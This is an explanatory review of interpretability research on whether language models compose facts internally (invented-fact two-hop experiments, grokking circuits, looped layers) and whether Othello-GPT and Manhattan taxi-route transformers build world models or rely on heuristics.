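When a language model correctly answers a multi-hop question about real people, it may have read the answer somewhere or guessed it from the wording. Researchers can mostly rule this out by inventing the facts. Suppose they teach a model that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate text, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier document links Russ with Showing, and the researchers know every sentence that taught the model either fact. If the model can name the city where Russ's spouse was born without first writing "Hay", it must have connected the two facts, either during training or while answering.

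### Invented couples

The example comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), for which Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birthplace. They fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on these chains: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the two single facts, each phrased in 30 ways.

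The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance. Even a weak ability to combine the facts should make the right city slightly more probable than the other cities in the dataset. Balesni and colleagues could check this for the two open models and found that the loss on the right answers was about the same as the loss on randomly shuffled answers.

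The researchers then tried the first of two fixes. They trained the marriages into Llama's layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could identify Hay before it reached the birthplace, but the loss stayed close to chance. They hadn't expected storage order to be the whole problem, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time.

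The second fix rewarded the model for representing the spouse at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that identified the spouse would then find the city.

### When one of the facts is real

Accuracy rose above chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. But as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, this allows the subject-object shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to filter out of SOCRATES. Llama 3 8B also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, where its attention heads could read them directly and the model didn't have to recall either from its weights.

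The best evidence for latent reasoning came from chains that began with an invented fact and ended with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked about real attributes of her favourite language, such as its creator. They built 17 datasets like this, each with around 20 invented facts. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. It therefore combined the facts in at most about 30% of the cases where it knew both.

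The researchers argue that no shortcut could produce this result. That is probably true for programming languages, but perhaps not for every dataset. In another of their examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname, so a model could guess the country from the name.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and they did not determine why. Experiments on much smaller models suggest an explanation.

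### A circuit that appears after long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world. The main version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000 single, or atomic, facts. An inferred fact chains two atomic facts. If relation r₁ links h to b, and r₂ links b to t, the model should complete "h r₁ r₂" with t.

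The model learned every atomic fact. The researchers built its training chains from 95% of these facts and left out the other 5%. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new chains built from the same 95% had not passed 9.2%. With about 50 times as many steps, this accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

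Activation patching and the logit lens revealed a two-step circuit in the finished model:

1. Layers up to 5 look up the first fact and place the bridge entity, b, at the position of r₁.
2. Layers above 5 combine b with r₂ and look up t.

The logit lens had shown the bridge b at that position even before grokking, long before the model used it to answer two-hop questions. This makes sense, because at r₁ the model has seen only "h r₁", which it has learned to complete with b. Before grokking, swapping the vector at r₁ for another barely affected the answer. The effect grew during grokking, which suggests that the upper layers were learning the second lookup.

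### When composing is cheaper than memorising

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how many facts each solution has to store. With 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact used in chains, the training set contains 273,600 chains. A model that memorises their answers has to store those as well as the 40,000 atomic facts, or 313,600 items in total. A model that composes facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 items. In training, the model memorises the answers first, but weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, favours the solution that stores fewer items over time.

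The ratio of inferred to atomic facts should therefore matter more than the amount of data, and the experiments supported this. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made little difference. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking.

These ratios are very high for this world, where the maximum is about 19 because each atomic fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own. At a ratio of 7.2, the training data contained 38% of all possible chains, and at a ratio of 18, it contained about 95%. Ordinary text surely states a far smaller share of the possible combinations of its facts.

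The same count helps explain the poor results with the invented couples. A model must store 450 extra items to memorise the two-hop answers in the training data, and composing them would require a second copy of 450 birthplaces, so composing saves nothing. The open models were also fine-tuned in a single pass through the data, without weight decay. This training put little pressure on them to compose new facts, so their failure is weak evidence that large models can't learn to do so. Balesni and colleagues themselves mention the low ratio as a possible cause.

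### Why the second fact must be stored twice

A higher ratio might not have helped with the 243 new couples, because neither of their facts had appeared in a training chain. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of atomic facts out of the training chains, and their model never learned to chain those facts, even after 2 million training steps. It identified the bridge by layer 5, but its upper layers couldn't supply the second fact.

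When the model answers "b r₂" as a single question, it can look up t in its lower layers, and the upper layers only have to pass t on. In a chain, b isn't available until layer 5, after the layers that store the fact. The model therefore needs a second copy of the fact in its upper layers, and training creates one only for facts that serve as the second step of some training chain.

Models don't have this problem with comparisons. When Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, the models looked up both values in parallel in the same lower layers. After long training, they could also compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The difficulty therefore lies in looking up two facts in sequence rather than in using two facts at once.

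If this explanation is right, a model should be able to answer when the first fact has not appeared in training chains, but fail when the second fact has not. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested the two cases separately in the same kind of invented world. When the second fact had appeared in training chains, accuracy reached nearly 100% if the first fact had too, and over 80% if it had not. When the second fact had not appeared in training chains, accuracy stayed near zero, even though the model knew both facts. The circuit therefore correctly predicts which questions will fail, and this kind of evidence was missing for arithmetic.

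Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still answered correctly after the swap, first with vectors from facts used in chains and then with vectors from the other facts. Accuracy rose at the same time on the matching kinds of new chain. The model had learned to represent an entity in much the same way however the question described it, so the second lookup could work with new first facts.

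The researchers also blocked attention from the last position in layers 6 to 8. Blocking its attention to the bridge reduced accuracy on chains to nearly zero, while blocking its attention to the subject of a single fact had only a minor effect. Training on single facts therefore barely trains the upper layers to look anything up.

This could explain why Llama 3 8B succeeded with Scala but not with the invented couples. In the Scala chain, only the first fact, about Nadia, is new. The model may well have seen the second, about Scala's creator, at the end of other chains during its original training. With the couples, both facts are new. If the explanation is right, the model should also fail on chains that begin with a real fact and end with an invented one, which Balesni and colleagues didn't test.

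### Running the same layers twice

If the model needs a second copy because its upper layers can't use what the lower ones store, sharing weights between the two sets of layers should help. Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers and the last four the same weights, and their model learned to chain facts it had only seen separately, though more slowly than the others. Zhang and colleagues call this a looped architecture, because the vectors in effect pass through the same four layers twice. The table shows their results for GPT-style models.

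| Facts that appeared in training chains | Ordinary, invented world | Looped, invented world | Looped, Wikidata text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| First only | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

For the loop to work, the first pass must produce the bridge in a form the first layer can accept as input. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the bridge's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one.

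The size of the improvement is uncertain because the table gives 84% for chains in which both facts are new, while the same paper gives about 60% elsewhere. Depth also matters, as a looped model with only four layers reached about 10% on these chains.

They also trained only the upper layers of an ordinary model on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of words. This helped with new second facts too, even though the training included no new chains, but it adds another stage of training.

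### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues used text closer to ordinary language. They wrote biographies for 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The training text included every biography, but only some people also appeared in composed statements, such as one saying when a person's friend was born. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the people in the composed statements and tested them on the rest.

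The study compared nine ways of writing the extra training text. Composed statements that left out the friend's name raised a small GPT-2's two-hop accuracy to 54% when written as sentences and to 71% when written as bare subject-relation-object triples. Statements that included the name left accuracy at 2%, likely in part because a model can read the name in the text and doesn't have to work it out internally. A mixture of all these kinds of statement gave the best result, 76%.

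Accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every format for people who had never appeared in a composed statement, even in a Llama-style model that correctly answered 99% of the single-fact questions about them.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see compositions during pretraining before it can compose facts internally, but the looped models are an exception. The experiment also can't show which of the two facts needs the exposure, because unexposed people had only unexposed friends and enemies. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it is the second fact.

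The 76% may also overstate how much the model composes. The test questions were new in fine-tuning, but the earlier training text already included composed facts about the same people, so the model could have memorised some of the answers. Accuracy on three-hop questions never rose above 2%, even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations with particular individuals rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

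### A direct link without a shared document

In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on single facts and no chains, but also taught them to complete each bridge entity with itself, so that "b" is followed by "b". On the simplest dataset, where each subject leads to only one possible answer, models trained with this extra task answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, while models trained without it failed.

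To explain this, the researchers analysed a simplified model that keeps a list of scores for each input token and adds up the lists. For the chain "a r₁ r₂" with the answer c,

score(c) = s(a, c) + s(r₁, c) + s(r₂, c)

where s(a, c) is the score that the token a gives to c. The direct link then forms in four steps:

1. The tasks "b → b" and "b r₂ → c" make b's list favour both b and c.
2. The task "a r₁ → b" makes a's list favour b.
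3. Training tends to reuse the same pattern in several lists, so a's list comes to resemble b's and also favours c.
4. In the full chain, r₂ raises the scores of all possible final answers and lowers those of bridges, so c wins.

Lin and colleagues prove that this works in the simplified model when the dataset is large enough, and that the model fails without the extra task.

The model therefore gets the right answer without looking up b. It adds a subject's associations to a relation's preferences, much as the heads in Chughtai and colleagues' study do, so it would also fail on pairs of people like Anna and Ben. As the number of possible answers per subject rose, accuracy fell in both the simplified model and an ordinary GPT-2. Starting with smaller weights or using stronger weight decay slowed the decline. Either change also made the vector for "a r₁" more like the vector for b, as would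 be expected if the model were looking up b first.

Because of this mechanism, invented facts may not be a perfect control. Training on two facts in separate documents can apparently create a direct link between the subject and the answer, even if no document mentions both. A search for documents that mention both, like the one used to build SOCRATES, would miss such a link.

It is less clear that large models form links this way. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then left the first relation out of the prompt, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The right city became more probable for questions the models had learned to answer. But a model could easily infer that the prompt refers to the novel's author, since a novel can't be born.

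The researchers also suggest that pretraining already provides an identity bridge, because language models can repeat a word on request. The results on the invented couples are evidence against this. All four pretrained models performed at chance on that dataset, even though each person in it has one spouse and one relevant city, as in the simplest case here.

### Which real facts should combine

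The small models are more likely to learn to combine facts when the same second facts appear in many different training chains. An ordinary transformer can then combine facts when the first one is new, but not when the second one is. If large models work in the same way, their success on a two-hop question should depend mainly on how often the second fact ended a chain in their training text. This would fit Yang and colleagues' guess about why country questions are so much easier than year questions, although nobody has counted those chains.

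Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score on Greenblatt's questions is harder to explain this way, because few texts can have identified bromine, element 35, by a number such as Mozart's age at death. Large models may hold usable copies of common facts in their deeper layers for other reasons. The alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B ended in much later layers than the main ones.

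## A model trained on Othello moves

Like invented facts, board games let researchers control all of a model's input. Here, they give a model only lists of moves and study whether and how it computes where the pieces are. To do this, they look for a world model, an internal representation of the state of a task's world and the rules by which it changes.

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and a game lasts at most 60 moves. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are full, but the colour of each disc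 has to be worked out.

### A board inside the model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and about 25 million weights, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. Because the moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

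On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice on new games was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of neurons, which can combine features in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so the low error rate didn't come from the probes alone.

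Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure of the linear probes to their labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and as "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. Linear probes trained with these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes can't recover black and white as easily because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe can only add evidence about ownership to evidence about whose turn it is, and no such sum gives the right colour for all four combinations of owner and turn. A simple sum couldn't answer correctly about both Anna and Ben for the same reason.

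Both teams edited the model's internal board to test whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the internal vectors step by step until their probe's output for a square changed. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the stream at each layer. Both teams then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors per board. When the edit changed a disc's owner, the step-by-step method left an average of 0.12 errors and addition left 0.10. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from the represented board.

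The model's internal board doesn't explain every prediction. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the model may use simpler cues that need only part of the board. Editing the internal board still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors on average, so these cues would supplement the board rather than replace it.

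Other networks also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and found that they learned very similar board features.

### The A4 rule

Othello-GPT could work out the board accurately with a compact procedure or with many fallible rules. In 2024, a team in a research training programme under Neel Nanda examined the model's internals to find out which. They concluded that it most likely uses many independent heuristics, both to work out the board and to find the legal moves.

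Their most detailed example concerns the move A4. In their notation, letters name the rows from the top and numbers name the columns, so A4 is on the top edge and B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it. The layers are numbered 0 to 7. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note on this example, starts with a game in which the probe's reading of C4 was undecided after layer 0 and correct after layer 1. Much of the change came from neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421), which shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

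The rule makes sense because the turn has just passed to the other player. If A4 trapped discs in the column below it, they now belong to the player who has just moved, which makes them "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The neuron applies the rule in three steps:

1. When the last move is A4, the move's own vector and a neuron in layer 0 that detects A4 both push L1N421 to fire.
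2. Another neuron in layer 0, L0N377, blocks L1N421 if B4 is still empty. If an earlier move filled B4, three attention heads carry that information to the current position and switch L0N377 off.
3. If L1N421 fires, it adds a vector to the stream that shifts all three squares towards "yours".

The note traces the check for B4 but not the corresponding check for C4.

The rule was right about B4 and C4 in 37 of the 50 games examined. In another six, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron correctly did not activate. In the remaining seven, the neuron activated when it should not have. For example, if White plays A4 and traps black discs only along the top row, the black discs on B4 and C4 stay black because no white disc further down the column closes the line. It is then Black's turn, so both discs are "mine", yet L1N421 shifts them towards "yours".

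Later layers corrected all seven errors. In one game, the probe read both squares as "yours" after layer 2, gave no clear reading after layer 3 and read them correctly as "mine" after layer 4. In the other games, the reading settled on the right answer between layers 1 and 4. The note doesn't identify the components that made these corrections.

L1N421 therefore fits the definition of a heuristic unusually well, because anyone who knows the rule can list the boards where it fails. It is also only part of an ensemble. In the original game, the rule accounted for 20% to 25% of the change at C4, and two other neurons that shift several squares below A4 towards "yours" also contributed.

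The team's evidence that the model uses many more such rules was less direct. Across many games, the probe's reading of a square often swung back and forth in layers 0 to 4, as it would if fallible rules kept adding to and correcting one another. But the team had trained the probe on layer 6, so some of the swings may come from applying it to earlier layers, where the model might store the board slightly differently.

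### Finding the legal moves

Once the model has worked out the state of the board, it has to find the legal moves, which are the empty squares where the player can trap opposing discs. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns that make a move there legal, such as two opposing discs to its right followed by one of the player's own. The team looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any of a particular group of patterns that make the same move legal.

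They found 610 such neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. F1 is high only if a neuron fires on nearly all the boards that contain one of its patterns and on very few others. In layers 4 to 6, the neurons above this threshold covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns on the team's list. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons not tied to a single move, coverage rose to 90.6%.

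Ablation showed that these neurons affect the output, but the direction depended on the layer:

- In layers 0 to 2, the team found few pattern neurons.
- In layers 3 to 6, removing a pattern neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%.
- In layer 7, removing one *raised* the probability of its move by 15% on average.

The neurons in the last layer therefore lower the scores of legal moves. The team suggests that the model has to spread its probability evenly, so the last layer may reduce the scores of moves that earlier layers promoted too strongly. The effect in layers 3 to 6 is specific but small, perhaps because other neurons support the same move.

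Pattern neurons differ from L1N421 because whenever a board contains one of their patterns, the corresponding move is legal. A perfect pattern neuron would never be wrong when it fired, but it would miss boards where another pattern makes the same move legal. Together, such neurons could carry out an exact rule, as the three gates of the binary adder do.

Other parts of the model look more like rough heuristics. "Clock neurons" respond mainly to how many moves have been played, rather than which ones. This helps predict legal moves because corners and edges can't be reached in the first few moves and are much more likely to be legal later. Early layers also give higher scores to empty squares that touch an occupied one, which include every legal move but also many illegal ones.

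The team called their report interim and said they couldn't rule out that the model learned a single succinct algorithm in addition to these rules. They suggested studying the rare illegal moves, which might occur on unusual boards that the heuristics handle badly.

### Eight layers for sixty moves

Othello-GPT can't use the obvious compact procedure for Othello, which is to replay the game by placing each disc in turn and flipping the discs it traps. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that the model would need one layer per move, or 60 layers for the longest game.

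The limit comes from the order in which a transformer computes. To find out which discs move 40 flipped, a program that replays the game needs the finished board after move 39. Suppose the model finishes that board in layer 5, at the position of move 39. The position of move 40 can read it only from layer 6 onwards, and the position of move 41 can read the updated result only from layer 7 onwards. Each update takes at least one more layer, so eight layers can't perform 40 updates in sequence. The model has to estimate the current board from earlier boards that it has only partly worked out.

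Critics of the heuristic interpretation concluded from this that a collection of rules that are probably right, with later layers correcting the mistakes, may be close to the best that a model of this shape can do. The rules would then be weak evidence about whether training favours heuristics over algorithms, because the model could never have implemented the algorithm that people have in mind. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives some support for this. It found that linear probes could read the board even in a one-layer Othello model, which can't chain two updates.

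The other conclusion was that parallel algorithms often look like collections of local checks. A program that finds legal moves would loop over every square and direction, applying the same test each time. A transformer has to run these tests in parallel with separate neurons, so it has the tests but no loop. The critics proposed asking instead whether a short description could generate all the tests, as the carry rule generates the gates of an adder of any width.

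For the legal-move patterns, it can. Each pattern has one or more opposing discs between the new disc and one of the player's own, which lies k squares away, where k runs from 2 to 7. Four directions run along rows and columns, and four run diagonally, so the whole board has

4 × 8 × (8 − k) + 4 × (8 − k)²

patterns for each k. Adding these up for all six values of k gives 672 + 364 = 1,036, exactly the team's total. (This count includes the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play. Without them there are 960 patterns, and if the team's percentages use the larger total, their stricter coverage figure should be about 81%.) So a model that had a neuron for every pattern would be carrying out the game's own rule, written out in full.

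The A4 rule is harder to defend in this way. The rules of Othello don't imply that playing A4 always flips B4 and C4 below it. Still, a short description might generate many approximate rules of the same form, such as "after a move on the edge, assume that the discs next to it in a line have flipped". L1N421 works only for A4, but other neurons could do the same for other squares.

The argument from depth rules out replaying a long game one move at a time, but it doesn't prove that every exact method needs 60 layers. It also doesn't explain why particular rules are wrong on particular boards.

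### What would decide the matter

As with arithmetic, the most direct test would be to predict the model's errors from its rules. If particular combinations of misfiring rules explain the errors, the heuristic account becomes much stronger. If a few general statements can generate all the rules, and the errors look like random deviations from those statements, the model is better described as running an approximate parallel algorithm.

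Another test takes less work and uses the board's symmetry. The starting position looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, so rotating every move in a legal game produces another legal game. Researchers could rotate games in which the model makes a mistake. If the same mistakes appeared in the rotated games, they would probably come from a gap in a general rule. If most of them disappeared, the model must treat equivalent squares differently, although small random differences between its weights could have the same effect.

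Researchers could test the argument from depth by giving a model the finished board as input, so that it has no game to replay. One of the critics guessed that this model would learn an exact method. If it still learned patchy rules, limited depth couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also keep the original task and train a much deeper and narrower model on it.

### Rules that failed a test

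*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 write-up of a bachelor's thesis project, tested whether neurons with clear rules account for the flips. Each rule specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and a disc that closes the line. For example, neuron L1N1411 seemed to fire when a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 trapped discs on the diagonal that ends at C2.

The student matched neurons to rules using 10,000 games, then, for each move, kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others to their average output. If the rules explained the flips, the remaining neurons should have reproduced most of the changes that the probe for flipped discs detected in the normal model. They did no better than when *every* neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that few were set to their average.

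The write-up calls this mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. "Mild" seems right, because the test covered one narrow family of rules, and the student checked only one example thoroughly and warned of a possible bug. But the result also counts against the simplest version of the critics' view. The family contained the same kind of rule for every square and direction, as a short general description would generate, and the neurons that matched these rules didn't carry them out.

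The project had more success with attention. Many heads attend mainly to the current player's past moves or mainly to the opponent's, with more weight on recent moves. The thesis proposes that these heads copy each disc's owner from the model's representations of the board at earlier moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the model represented D3 as white at move 18, although the disc there had flipped to black at move 16. At move 19, attention in layer 1 used information from move 16 to correct the colour.

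A simplified version of this copying, based on four kinds of direction in the stream, agreed with the attention layers' real output on 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some layers and positions. The copying looks more systematic than a list of unrelated rules, because the heads apply a similar operation across much of the board. It also shows how a shallow model can partly make up for its lack of depth. Each layer can average several recent estimates of the board and then revise the result, instead of replaying the game.

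### Describing neurons with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to find rules that previously had to be searched for by hand. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the board, such as whether E2 is empty, to predict how strongly one neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model's accuracy stayed high when the well-described neurons were replaced with their trees, but fell sharply when those neurons were removed.

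A second experiment tested the rules one at a time. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two different patterns that make a move there legal and removed the neurons whose trees matched one of them. The table shows the results on boards that contained only that pattern and on boards that contained only the other. It leaves out the 12 squares around the centre, where the neurons' roles seemed to overlap more and the results were weaker.

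| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The trees therefore predicted on which boards the model would do worse when particular neurons were removed. But about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their original probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms they missed. Some of these may be rules too long for their trees, since checking a pattern of five squares takes more than four questions.

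This is good evidence for rule neurons, but mostly in layers 5 and 6, where the dispute matters least. Those layers contain the neurons that fit best. They turn a board into legal moves, and a one-sentence rule generates all the patterns needed for that step. Decision trees were worse at describing the earlier layers, which compute who owns each disc, and the general rule, if there is one, is hardest to find in those layers.

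### Shared structure in the board code

A linear probe for Othello uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. This makes the board look like a long list of unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, "empty", "mine" or "yours". It turns the model's stream into a matrix B and scores each combination as

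score(square, state) = rᵀBf

The same "mine" vector therefore has to work for all 64 squares. The restricted probe still reached 99% accuracy, with only 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. When a general compression method reduced the ordinary probe to the same size, its accuracy was only 85%, so the shared parts are more than a side effect of compression.

The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, which the model was never shown. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the vector space were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity. This fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the model's internal vectors with random codes for the same boards.

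These findings let us describe the model's representation of the board more simply than as 192 unrelated directions. We learn much less from them about how the model computes the board state, because many different local rules could all store their results in the same encoding. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT uses the separate parts or performs this multiplication.

### Illegal moves

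The timing of the model's errors could help settle the question. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported can be much lower because it counts only the model's top choice. The rise would be expected if a shallow model struggled to track a long history, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation or trace the errors to particular neurons.

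They also sorted illegal moves into three types: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three illegal types from each other. The model therefore encodes information about the rules as well as the position of the discs, though the probes don't show that it uses this information to choose moves.

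A second detector, which needed no labelled examples, measured how far the internal vector moves from one turn to the next and looked for a change in this distance around an illegal move. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on moves that trap no discs (76%) than on moves onto occupied squares (60%). Illegal moves tend to disturb the model's representation of the game, but too weakly for this detector to identify individual violations reliably.

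A model that nearly always picks legal moves may still not represent the board consistently. Cao and colleagues cite tests of a version trained on championship games. This version could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board.

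## A model trained on New York taxi routes

If a model keeps track of the state of its world, it should make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests on this idea and applied them to Othello models, among others. Their main example is a set of transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Researchers can draw the map that a model's routes imply and compare it with the real street map.

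### Three kinds of route

Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, the moves between them and an end marker. Each move is one of eight compass directions, such as "N" or "SE". The sequences contain no coordinates, so intersections appear only as arbitrary labels. The underlying map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. For the first two, they took pickup and drop-off points from public records of taxi rides in early 2014 and filled in the routes themselves.

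- *Shortest paths* contains the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* contains the shortest routes after the researchers lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, in 50 different ways (31 million routes).
- *Random walks* contains routes of 3 to 100 random moves from a random intersection, with the last intersection named as the destination (91 million routes).

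The models have the same design as GPT-2. The one trained on shortest paths has 89 million weights and the other two have 1.5 billion.

All three models did well on new pairs of origin and destination. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest. Each model's top choice for the next move was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues had used the same two tests, legal moves and probes, to argue that Othello-GPT represents the board.

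### Two histories, one state

Vafa and colleagues treat the street network as a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each state and move. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination, so Manhattan's 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states (4,580²). A move is invalid if there is no street in that direction.

Researchers can use the Myhill-Nerode theorem to compare states without looking inside the model. In the smallest automaton for a task, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both.

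Suppose a town has one straight street with four intersections, A, B, C and D, from west to east. Taxis can drive east (E) or west (W), and we ignore their destinations. Only E is legal at A and only W is legal at D, but both moves are legal at B and C, so no single move can distinguish B from C. The two-move sequence EE can, because it leads from B to D but runs off the end of the street from C.

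Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between one state and another as the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, and that would no longer distinguish the two without their last move. For B against C, the continuations of up to four moves in the boundary are EE, EWEE and WEEE.

Now imagine a faulty model that tracks a taxi correctly until the taxi turns round, and from then on accepts both directions everywhere.

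The *compression* test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Suppose one taxi starts at B and drives E, W, and another starts at D and drives W, W. Both end at B, where WW would run off the western end. The model correctly rejects WW after the second history but accepts it after the first, because it no longer tracks the taxi's position correctly. The true boundary between B and itself is empty, so this one difference gives the model a compression precision of 0 for the pair. If we tested only single moves, the model would accept E and W after both histories and score 1.

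The *distinction* test takes histories that end in different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one:

recall = share of the true boundary that the model also finds
precision = share of the model's boundary that is correct

Suppose one taxi has driven east from A to B and another from B to C. The model correctly accepts EE (two more moves east) for the first taxi and rejects it for the second. It should also accept EWEE and WEEE only for the first taxi, but it accepts them for both, because it accepts any move once a taxi has turned round. For continuations of up to four moves, its recall is therefore 1/3, since it distinguishes the taxis on only one of these three continuations, and its precision is 1, since that distinction is correct.

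For Manhattan, the full boundaries are far too large to compute. The researchers instead sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. They count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. If the model rejects any move in any of the 30 continuations, the pair of histories fails the compression test.

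### High scores for single moves

The models that had looked almost equally good on the older tests differed widely on the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Position found by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
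| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

A legal next move can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

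The same thing happens with the taxi models. The random-walk model's compression precision was 100% when continuations were limited to a single move, but 50% with full continuations.

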